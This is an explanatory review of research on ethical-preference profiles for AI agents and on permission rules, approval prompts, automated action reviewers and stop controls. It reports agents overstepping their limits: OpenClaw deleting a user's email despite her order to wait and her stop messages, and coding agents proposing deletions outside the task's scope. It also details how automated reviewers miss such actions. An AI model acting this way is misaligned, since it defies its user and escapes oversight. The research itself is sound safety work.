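The Exosoul researchers were also dissatisfied with their first questionnaire. A year later, in *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had abandoned its approach mainly because of its "poor predictive powers". They concluded that labelling someone as idealistic or Machiavellian was neither necessary nor sufficient for working out how she would act in a particular case.

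### Thirteen everyday scenarios

The new questionnaire has thirteen short scenarios. In one, the respondent is leaving a post office when the machine that manages the queue breaks down and a clerk starts writing numbers by hand. She has to decide whether to stop and help. In others, she finds a wallet containing 1,000 euros and no ID, or has a roommate who showers every day during water rationing.

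She answers yes or no, and then rates from 1 to 5 how much each of four reasons weighed on her choice:

- the consequences for others
- the consequences for herself
- her personal experiences
- respect for the law

The ratings are useful because people can make the same choice for different reasons. Suppose two people leave the fruit on a tree in a private park, one because taking it is illegal and the other because the gardener might want it. If the park became public, the first might pick the fruit, but the second probably wouldn't.

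In a first trial, 122 people started the questionnaire and 88 finished it, taking 26 minutes on average. When asked whether they would go through an open gate and steal some fruit, 86% said no. They rated respect for the law at 4.04 on average. The researchers had written the scenario to bring out that reason, so they took this as a sign that it worked. But the same people rated personal experience at 4.01. That reason scored highly almost everywhere, so the researchers concluded that it wasn't very informative and planned to replace it with two others, the satisfaction of having made the choice and how the choice makes the person look.

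The trial didn't test whether the answers predict anything. Such a test would need questions on which people disagree. Of the 88 respondents, 83 said they would not secretly raise their own exam grades, so a program with no information about them could predict "no" for everyone and be right 94% of the time.

### From an answer to a recommendation

Software that manages queues cannot directly use a person's yes-or-no answer about a fruit tree. Donati and colleagues use a formal model of moral dispositions to turn such an answer into something the software can use. In the fruit tree example, the model works as follows.

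1. **The designer describes the setting** as a list of features that are true or false. Here these are private property, nobody watching, a gate or other access control, the access control not in use, and something desirable within reach.
2. **The designer rates each option** from 1 to 5 on the four reasons. The 2026 model puts them in a new order, and widens respect for the law to social norms: consequences for others, consequences for oneself, social norms, personal experience. Taking a fruit gets (1, 4, 1, 3), and leaving it gets (5, 2, 5, 4).
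3. **The user answers.** Suppose she takes the fruit and rates her reasons (1, 5, 1, 5).
4. **The software checks that her reasons fit her choice.** It compares her ratings *u* with the designer's ratings *v* for the option she chose, using the formula Σ min(*uᵢ*, *vᵢ*) / Σ max(*uᵢ*, *vᵢ*). This gives (1 + 4 + 1 + 3) / (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9/12 = 0.75. In the paper's example the result has to exceed 0.7, so the answer counts as consistent.
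5. **The software stores a disposition.** In this setting, when she can choose between an option rated (1, 4, 1, 3) and one rated (5, 2, 5, 4), she tends to choose (1, 4, 1, 3).

If she had left the fruit and given the same reasons, the result would have been 8/20 = 0.4, and the software would have stored nothing.

The stored disposition does not mention fruit, so the software can apply it elsewhere. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the model that generalised more crudely. It applied a preference from one scenario to every other scenario that raised the same reasons, and it left the consistency check to an unspecified "oracle".

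When the user meets a new situation, the software describes the setting and the options in the same terms. If both match a stored disposition exactly, it recommends the corresponding option. Exact matches will be rare. For other cases, the 2026 paper lists possible rules without choosing between them. The software could use the disposition whose setting differs in the fewest features, or the one with the most similar options. It could also do nothing, or pick at random.

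In the paper's example of a new situation, a digital assistant is holding a place in a queue for its user and could swap with a person in a wheelchair. Swapping gets (4, 4, 4, 5) and keeping the place gets (4, 4, 2, 2). The assistant swaps if the user once chose something similar to swapping in a similar setting.

The choice of rule matters a lot. Suppose the assistant has only a woman's fruit answer on record and compares only the options. Under the same formula, keeping her place in the queue resembles taking the fruit (0.62) more than swapping places does (0.53). The assistant would infer from her once taking an apple in an empty park that she won't make way for someone in a wheelchair. Comparing the settings as well would help, since a queue has little in common with a park, but only if the assistant can also conclude that no recorded answer is close enough, and ask her.

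The consistency check is also flawed because it treats the designer's ratings as the right answer. Donati and colleagues imagine a designer who rates the reasons for helping the post office clerk at (5, 2, 4, 1) and, separately, a user who helps him and rates her reasons (5, 2, 2, 5). These numbers are only illustrations, but comparing them gives a score of 10/16, or about 0.63, so with a threshold of 0.7 the software would discard her answer. Most of the mismatch comes from personal experience, which the designer rated 1 and she rated 5. People in the 2023 trial rated that reason highly in almost every scenario, so a check based on this designer's ratings would probably discard many sincere answers.

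The software also uses her reasons only to filter answers. Once an answer passes, the software stores the designer's ratings for the option instead of hers. Suppose she takes the fruit for a sick neighbour and rates her reasons (5, 4, 1, 3). The similarity is 0.69, so the software narrowly rejects her answer. With a slightly lower threshold, it would accept the answer and group her with the people who took the fruit for themselves.

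Donati and colleagues also accept that four reasons may be too coarse a description of a situation, and that some of the questionnaire's words, such as "messy line" and "steal", are loaded. They replaced "steal" with "grab" and consider the change harmless because their paper reports no experiment. But it could well matter in a real questionnaire, because the 86% who said no in 2023 were refusing to "steal", and some might have been willing to "grab" an apple.

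The model also assumes that people act consistently in similar settings. When someone known to be helpful acts selfishly, Donati and colleagues presume that something interfered with her disposition. This presumption is often correct, but it makes the model hard to refute, because an interfering factor can explain away any wrong prediction. Nobody has yet tested the model on users.

### What language models can predict

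The Exosoul group hopes that language models will eventually build profiles automatically from what a user writes, says and does. As a first step, Migliarini and colleagues gave 16 models 30 scenarios based on the questionnaire, without any examples to learn from. For each scenario, the models chose which of utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics fitted best, and judged whether the action was acceptable under that theory. Agreement among the models averaged 73.3% on the theory and 86.7% on acceptability.

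These figures measure how much the models agree with each other, so they don't show whether a model can predict what one person would do. The researchers suggest letting software handle cases where the models agree and passing the rest to a human. But all 16 models found it acceptable to hand a wallet with 1,000 euros to the police, while one of the three ethicists who answered the same questions did not. The models can be unanimous where experts differ, so their agreement is weak evidence that a particular user would agree with them.

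Researchers who want to predict individuals build "digital twins" by giving a language model a lot of information about one person and asking it to answer as that person would. Park and colleagues interviewed people for two hours, while *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used people's answers to more than 500 questions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) came closer to moral profiling. It showed models 20 of a person's choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney, and asked the models to predict 20 more.

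| | Park and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Dickerson and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,052 | 1,784 | 132 |
| Predicted | Answers to 150 social survey questions | 164 outcomes in 19 new studies | Choices between two patients |
| Score without data on the person | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 | 54–64% |
| Score with data on the person | 72.8% (interview and survey) | 0.748 | 51–64% |
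| Comparison | 79.5% (the person's own answers two weeks later) | 0.746 (demographic facts only) | 77% and 82% (simple models fitted to each person) |

Park and colleagues report the most encouraging result. In the revised version of their study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the model's predictions of people's opinions and personality were about two thirds of the way from the accuracy of guessing the most common answer to the consistency of people's own answers. But in economic games with real money, the interview and survey answers did not improve predictions. The average error was 0.29 with those answers, 0.27 for a model that had only demographic facts, and 0.21 between people's own choices two weeks apart.

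The scores in Peng and colleagues' study are harder to interpret, because they measure how close a twin's answer is to the person's rather than whether the two match. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Random answers score 0.629. The twins did little better than a model given no information about the person, and no better, within statistical error, than one given 14 demographic facts, such as age, religion and political party. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20, which is weak but higher than the 0.15 for demographic facts alone.

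The difference between the two studies probably comes partly from their questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers about politics, religion and family from material on much the same subjects, although they removed questions that overlapped too closely. Peng and colleagues invited people back for new studies on topics from luxury goods to privacy. A personal agent will face both kinds of question and is likely to do worse on subjects its user has never mentioned.

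In the kidney study, the language models hardly benefited from seeing a person's earlier choices, and several did worse. Yet a decision tree and a small neural network, fitted to the same 20 choices, predicted 77% and 82% of the rest, so the choices contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it. The simple models had an advantage because each patient was described by a few attributes, such as age and drinking habits, and everyday decisions can rarely be described so simply. The language models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well behind today's, and newer ones may learn more from examples.

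Dickerson and colleagues also found that language models rarely express indecision. When they could choose to flip a coin, most models still picked a patient, while people were more willing to flip the coin. This is a problem for an agent that is supposed to ask the user when she would be torn.

Other tests had similar results. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built personas from survey panel members' answers before 2023, then compared the personas' answers with the same people's later ones. The personas matched the spread of answers across a group better than they predicted individuals' answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many models stay close to the population average when they predict personality, and warns that a low average error doesn't prove that a model has captured the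 individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

### How a profile goes wrong

Even a profile that was accurate when the user made it can fail, because small changes in a situation can change her choice. Donati and colleagues consider a version of the fruit scenario in which fruit is also rotting on the ground. Some people who would have left the tree alone might now take some fruit, since nobody seems to be harvesting it. The choice can also depend on which options are available. A person may choose the apple when offered an apple, a peach and a pear, but the peach when there is no pear. When a profile fails in these ways, the user tends to accept most of what the agent does but repeatedly reverse its decisions in one type of situation.

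Values can also drift, though in 2022 the Exosoul group expected its profiles to be fairly stable because they rested partly on personality traits, which generally don't change from year to year. Answers to specific questions are much less stable. When Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks, people gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time. Few of them can have changed their values that quickly, so most of the inconsistency is probably noise. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that noise in people's own answers limits how well any digital twin can match them.

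A designer needs a way to tell a change in a user's values from chance variation in her choices. Suppose a user normally reverses 5% of an agent's decisions about gifts to charity. If her views haven't changed, she will reverse three or more out of ten only about 1% of the time, so three reversals are a good reason to ask whether they have. One reversal means very little, because it would happen in almost a third of sets of ten decisions anyway. This only works if she checks the agent's decisions, because otherwise she won't reverse any of them.

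When what a user says conflicts with what she does, it isn't obvious which the agent should follow. Someone who says she wants ethically sourced coffee but always buys the cheapest may not care as much as she claims, may be short of money, or may want an agent because it would help her change that habit. The agent can't tell from her purchases which explanation is right, so it should show her the conflict and let her decide.

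A profile can reveal things a person never meant to disclose. The first Exosoul questionnaire had no questions about party politics, but it measured normativism, which Alfieri and colleagues describe as associated with the political right. Anyone who obtained the scores could make a fair guess at how a student votes, which is one reason it matters who holds the profile. A website without access to the profile could still learn something from the choices the person's agent makes. Users are unlikely to notice such leaks, so the designer has to look for them, for instance by testing whether a program can guess people's religion or politics from their profiles.

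The opposite mistake is to fill the gaps in a profile with stereotypes. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study were about as accurate with 14 demographic facts as with 500 answers, so the researchers suspect that the twins relied mostly on what is typical of demographic groups. An agent that did the same for a religious user whose views are unusual for her church would act on the church's views instead of hers.

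### Correcting the profile

Exosoul is designed to handle errors by revising the user's profile while the system runs. A new user answers a questionnaire and receives a default profile. When a website or app raises an ethical question, the software uses the profile to propose an answer, the user confirms or changes it, and her feedback goes into a customised version of the profile. Alfieri and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the profile must be "constantly enriched" in this way, but they left how to update it to future research.

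Donati and colleagues suggest storing such corrections by writing preferences as rules with exceptions, such as "do A unless C is true, in which case do B." If a user who normally gives up her place to older people takes it back once because she has a train to catch, the software can add an exception for trains and keep the rule. They also propose learning rules from a user's accumulated answers, though this too remains a plan.

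Correcting decisions one at a time is slow, so a user may prefer to correct the system's inferences about her. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model inferred people's preferences from their choices between pairs of options and expressed them in plain language. In one version, participants saw the three strongest inferences and could affirm or remove each one. The experiment covered moral dilemmas with 450 people and films with 449. If an agent used this approach, a user could remove a wrong inference before it affected many decisions, but removing a correct one would do damage across just as many.

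The person can only check a profile short enough to read, and shortening it may make predictions less accurate. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In one study, summarising interviews barely reduced the accuracy of predictions. In another, using the data from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which Peng and colleagues also used, predictions from a summary were less accurate than those from the full set of answers. The agent could predict from the full record and show the person the summary, but then she would be approving a description that the agent doesn't use.

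For a narrow task, the kidney study suggests a simpler method. The designer could collect about 40 of the user's choices of the kind the agent will have to make, fit a small model to half of them, and test it on the other half. The designer could then compare the model's accuracy with that of always predicting the most common choice among users. If the model is no more accurate, it provides no useful information about this user beyond what people usually want, and the agent should ask her.

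## Setting permissions, approving actions and stopping the system

Telling an agent to ask first does not guarantee that it will. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw go through her email. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting her messages anyway.

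Willison (2026) reproduces a user's own account of trying to stop an agent, with a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept running commands to clear out her older mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on.

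Yue says the agent lost her instruction to wait. The same approach had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text a language model can take in at once, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version, which in this case left out her instruction. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent later told her that it would save her request as a permanent rule. The article adds that OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction.

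A saved rule is harder to lose, but it is still an instruction, which the model reads and usually follows. An enforced limit is a check by separate software that sits between the agent and the account and can refuse a command. If Yue had connected OpenClaw through software that could search and read her email but not delete it, the delete commands would have failed whether or not the model still had her instruction.

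OpenClaw did have one such control. Readers told Yue that the program itself recognises a message containing only "stop", so halting the agent doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. She had not sent a message like that.

### How a rule becomes a limit

A permission rule is a standing instruction to allow a kind of action, ask about it first, or never take it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared how 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents handle such rules. They divide the work into three steps. Take the rule "ask me before deleting any email":

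1. The person states the rule. She might write it as a sentence, choose "ask" from a menu, or fill in a structured form. One of the proposed systems even lets her write program code.
2. The system translates the rule into something that software can check, such as a list of commands that need her approval. A menu choice translates directly. A sentence usually needs a language model to interpret it, and some systems skip the first step and have a model predict the rule from whatever she asked the agent to do.
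3. The system enforces the rule whenever the agent tries to act. Ordinary program code can compare the command with the list, or a second language model can judge whether the action complies. The system can also show an approval prompt, which is a request that she accept or refuse one action before the agent carries it out.

An error at any step can make the rule fail. If the translation covers "delete" but misses "move to trash", the third step will enforce an incomplete list even if it works correctly.

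The 21 proposals pursued three aims. Twelve tried to keep the user's effort low. Eleven expressed rules in a formal language so that software can work out exactly what a rule covers. Twelve enforced rules deterministically, which here means that ordinary code or the user makes the decision, never a language model. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieved all three aims.

The aims conflict mainly at the step of translating a user's wishes into rules. It is easiest for users to state a rule in a plain sentence, or to state none, but then a language model has to work out what they meant. A formal rule removes the guesswork, but few people could or would write one. Asking users each time avoids both problems but puts all the effort back on them.

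Two systems came close. AC4A accepts rules as sentences or menu choices but never defines them formally, and it relies on checks supplied by the makers of outside tools. Those checks may themselves use AI. PRUDENTIA labels information as private or public and controls where it can go. It enforces formal rules deterministically, but it asks the user on every request whether to override its defaults. The gap may be narrower than the survey concludes, because the survey itself lists a third system, FORGE, under all three headings. Even a system that fit all three headings would guarantee only that software applies the formal rule, not that the rule matches what the user had in mind.

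The commercial agents were worse on all three counts. Michael and Roesner tried them in May and June 2026 and found that most either asked constantly or left the decision to a language model that users could barely see or control:

- The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but under it Claude created an email draft without asking. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to be asked every time had no way to insist on it.
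- Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, kept its access to a folder in any old session that the user reopened. The researchers found no way to withdraw this access within the app.
- ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve any in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission rules at all for the remote browser it controlled, and it opened Gmail there freely.
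- OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a clearly labelled setting for automated review, but it applied to every tool or none.

### Allow, ask or never

Standing rules may be a good way to avoid this choice, because the user decides once, in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether they protect people who don't work in software, with discouraging results.

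The 113 participants, all living in the United States, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. It sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport, and wrapped up their travel plans. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the person asked for. The assistant tried to:

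- call the airport to confirm the flight
- add $12 travel insurance
- permanently delete an old work timesheet
- read recent bank transactions
- post publicly that the user was travelling
- buy a $25 airport lounge pass
- read the user's private messages

One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight go ahead and referring ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. Participants in the third group first chose a rule ("do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions fit none of the categories and ran automatically.

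| | Case-by-case approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions attempted | 238 | 308 | 245 |
| Overreach actions let through | 96 (40%) | 142 (46%) | 148 (60%) |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The 35 people with standing rules faced 245 overreach actions, seven each, and let 148 of them (60%) through. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. That is roughly one extra unrequested action per person over the day. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time they saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

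Most of the rules left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, participants were prompted about 199 of the 245 overreach actions and approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

The few rules that settled something in advance stopped more overreach than they let through, though "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. The gap between the groups comes from how they answered prompts, since these participants approved 67% of them, against 40% in the case-by-case group. If they had approved prompts at the case-by-case group's rate, about 95 of the 245 actions (39%) would have gone through, almost exactly the case-by-case result.

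The reason isn't clear. The 60% already counts every automatic block as a refusal, so the explanation isn't that strict people chose "never" and left only lenient ones to answer prompts. The approvals don't look like reflexes either, because people took an average of about nine seconds to answer each prompt that an "ask" rule produced, which is long enough to read a one-line description. Two possible explanations, neither of them tested, are that writing rules made people feel they had already been careful, or that a prompt seemed more legitimate when it followed from their own rule.

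Participants' earlier answers partly explain why "ask" was popular. Before the simulated day, they said how they would want an assistant to handle two examples in each category. When someone's two answers differed, they usually chose "ask" (53 of 66 cases), which is sensible because no single rule for spending can both book the ride and refuse the lounge pass. But in the 22 cases where someone had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, they chose the matching rule only 11 times. In the private information category, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although every action was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing else. They could not have known that, and keeping their options open may have seemed reasonable. When prompts later came up for overreach that participants had said they would never want, they approved 24 of 56.

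People sometimes welcome overreach. Calling the airport went beyond the task, but 88% of the case-by-case group approved it. The pattern across groups remains when that action is excluded, with people approving 32% of overreach prompts in the case-by-case group, 40% under automated review and 61% under standing rules.

This is one study of a scripted session that took about eleven minutes, with no real money or private data at risk. The difference from automated review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nineteen of the 35 people with standing rules were not randomly assigned, because they joined later, when everyone new went into that group, but the gaps were slightly larger among those who were randomly assigned. The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the worse results, and narrower categories might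 have produced fewer "ask" rules.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control. As with the forecasting model that people could barely adjust, how much control they felt did not reliably indicate how much protection they had.

### How people answer prompts at work

Most of the evidence from daily use concerns programmers, who adopted agents early and in large numbers. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had reported 93% in March.

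Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so even someone who read every prompt closely would approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

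The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own files may well do better. Yan's case-by-case group refused 60% of overreach, but those participants answered only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and had nothing else to do. Still, if a user catches only 13.6% of errors, the agent should ask less often. In the earlier example, where the agent is right 95% of the time and answering costs the user 0.50 euros, it should ask only when a mistake would cost more than about 74 euros, instead of 10.

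Programmers describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

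Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security incidents or risky practices were more likely than the rest to approve actions without close review.

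Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. About half have written their own rules allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules allow any Python program, which is close to allowing anything. Yan's participants avoided firm rules, while these programmers adopted very broad ones, possibly because they were tired of the prompts. If so, users who start with a cautious "ask" rule could end up allowing everything after a few months.

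Experienced users use automatic approval more often, but they continue to supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and very experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%, most commonly to supply missing technical information or correct the agent. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected coding sessions from real users, found that they interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of prompts.

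A programmer can usually undo an agent's changes to code, so it is sensible to step in after the agent has acted. This works much less well when a personal agent sends emails or makes purchases, which are often harder to undo.

### Letting a model review the actions

If people approve nearly everything, a language model could check actions in their place. Anthropic made these checks the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Users of those apps will therefore see fewer approval prompts than Michael and Roesner did in the spring.

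Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder. A separate model reviews all other actions in up to two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the second stage reasons about the action before making the final decision.

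The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the content of web pages and files, where an attacker could have hidden instructions. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user what to do.

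Automated review did far better than people on the planted commands from the tester study, blocking 937 of 1,053 (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed. In March Anthropic ran the reviewer on a harder set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

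An independent test found much higher failure rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. The agents sometimes proposed actions outside the task's scope, and their automated reviewers approved 54% of these in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

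In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The correct answer covers only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so reviewers were marked against limits that nobody had told them about.

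Yang and colleagues then added one statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to a named user and a named project. They submitted the same actions for review again:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
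| Permitted actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Permitted actions blocked, scope stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

A stronger reviewer model brought no comparable gain. For Codex and Qwen Code, it approved slightly more out-of-scope actions than before. For Claude Code, it approved fewer, but only because it refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These are best-case results, because the researchers took the scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, while a real user would have to think of the restrictions herself.

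The two sets of results are compatible. Some commands would be dangerous for almost anyone, and automated reviewers are good at spotting those. Others are wrong only because of what a particular user wants, and reviewers can't detect those unless someone has stated the user's wishes. Flagging such an action doesn't always stop it, either. The reviewer in Yan's study referred every overreach action to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

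### Choosing what a rule covers

Few people know what a tool's technical name implies, so it makes sense to write rules about consequences, as Yan did. Software then has to sort each tool into the right category. Yan built a program in which a language model reads the developer's description of a tool and labels what the tool can do. On 100 tools the program had not seen before, its main label matched the human one 90% of the time, but the full set of labels matched only 69% of the time. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but caused more unnecessary prompts. Yan considers the program too unreliable to serve as a security barrier by itself. For common tools, such as email and payments, a company can have people check the labels.

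Narrower rules might also be easier for people to commit to. Yan suggests defining them by recipient, amount, purpose or type of data. A user who hesitates to allow all spending might allow up to $40 for things she has asked for.

To decide what the user has asked for, the agent needs a statement of scope for each task, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that one is well worth having. The agent could draft it for her to correct, such as "use only the airline's emails and my calendar, and book nothing except the ride". Her standing rules would then only have to cover what always applies. She can also help by naming the targets of her request directly. In the study, agents almost never went out of scope when requests did this, but with the vaguest requests they did so in 31% to 75% of cases, depending on the product.

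Read access should have its own rule. Coding agents generally treat reading as safe, and 98.1% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. But two of Yan's seven overreach actions only read data, and 61.7% of the practitioners said they would never let an agent access sensitive data. A personal agent that may read everything by default therefore has access that most of them would refuse.

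### When to interrupt

People pay less attention as prompts accumulate, so each unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less effective. A system could ask for approval of its plan before starting work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual actions. Many of the rejected plans probably wouldn't have caused harm and users just preferred another approach, but the rejections show that people engage with plans. An approved plan could also define what the system may do, and the system would interrupt again only if an action went outside the plan or would be hard to undo. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

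Long tasks may also need checkpoints. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which most of 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only once at the end, when an early mistake may already have spoiled everything that followed.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that the approval prompt show whether an action can be undone, and how. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. Because "ask" looks like a safe middle option, the settings screen could show which actions would trigger prompts, and roughly how often.

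The scope of a refusal should also be clear. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several of Codex's requests while debugging a program. The agent eventually stopped asking but continued the job, and he could not tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. It may have found a harmless alternative, which is often what a user wants. But two separate buttons would let the user specify whether they mean "don't open that password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", which a single "deny" button doesn't.

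### Changing and revoking rules

Only six of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey clearly let users change or revoke a rule later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Commercial agents generally do better, although Claude Cowork's folder access could not be revoked. Users need to find a permission before they can revoke it, so the system needs to list every active rule in one place, as one of the practitioners asked. A change should take effect even in the middle of a task, and it should also apply to old sessions and any helper agents that the main agent has started.

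Rules that the system learns from the user's decisions need particular care. Two of the proposals update their rules this way and give her no way to prevent or reverse it. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals of messages to the same person, the agent could propose a rule allowing them. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. Yan's version partly guards against this by requiring the user to confirm the new rule, but she may accept that prompt without reading it too. It would be safer to propose such rules outside busy periods, limit them to one recipient or one kind of purchase, and let them expire unless she renews them.

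### Making stop work

OpenClaw's developers extended its list of stop phrases just after the incident. The release notes for a test version (OpenClaw, 2026) list new phrases including "stop openclaw", "please stop" and the exact words "do not do that", along with equivalents in other languages. The program now also accepts punctuation at the end. The phrase still has to be the whole message, presumably so that a request to stop a newsletter doesn't halt the agent. Two of Yue's three orders would now work, but the notes don't list the other one, "Stop don't do anything".

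No list of stop commands can cover everything a frightened user might write. Missing a request to stop is also much worse than halting unnecessarily, because the agent could empty an inbox, whereas an unnecessary halt wastes a few seconds. The program that runs the agent could pause whenever the user writes anything while the agent is deleting, sending or spending, and continue once she confirms. A stop button is better still, as long as it works from her phone and the program responds to it without involving the model.

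When the user stops an agent, the program should cancel the current command and all queued commands, halt any helper agents, and refuse new commands until the user restarts the agent. It should then list what the agent finished and what it left half done, because an agent that has cancelled one flight but not yet booked the next leaves the user worse off than if it had never started.

Even a perfect stop button depends on someone noticing the problem in time. Yue was watching, and the deletions still went on for at least three minutes. A limit on the number of deletions would work even if she wasn't watching. For example, the program could let the agent delete ten messages and then hold the next deletion until she approves it. Ordinary code would keep the count, so compaction would not affect it.

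## Settling conflicts between people who use such systems

A limit on deletions from Yue's inbox had to suit only her, but many delegated decisions involve something that other people also want, such as an elevator, a clinic appointment or a shared budget. Even if two users each give their agents sensible instructions and permissions, the agents may be unable to follow both sets of instructions at once. The design of the systems then largely determines which user has to give way.

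### Connectors, Mediators and auditors

Boltz and colleagues propose putting the Connector and the Mediator between the person and the system that provides a service, so that the system doesn't decide how much its users' preferences count. An outside body would check the Connector and the Mediator.

The person deals with the system only through her Connector, which she controls entirely. It negotiates for her, shows her the outcome and the reasons for it, and lets her intervene. It also has to detect when her behaviour no longer matches its record of her, and update the record.

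The Mediator sits between the Connectors and the system. It enforces hard ethics and looks for a compromise between what the users prefer and what the system needs to provide the service. One system could have several Mediators, each specialised in a different set of rules. A Mediator must be updated when the law changes. If the system changes, the Mediator may need to ask people, through their Connectors, about decisions nobody had to make before.

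Both the Connector and the Mediator store human models, which describe a person and include her ethical profile. She has a separate model for each system she uses. The system stores no human models and must request the information it needs from the Mediator. This should reduce profiling, because the Connector supplies the person's choices and the system no longer has to infer them.

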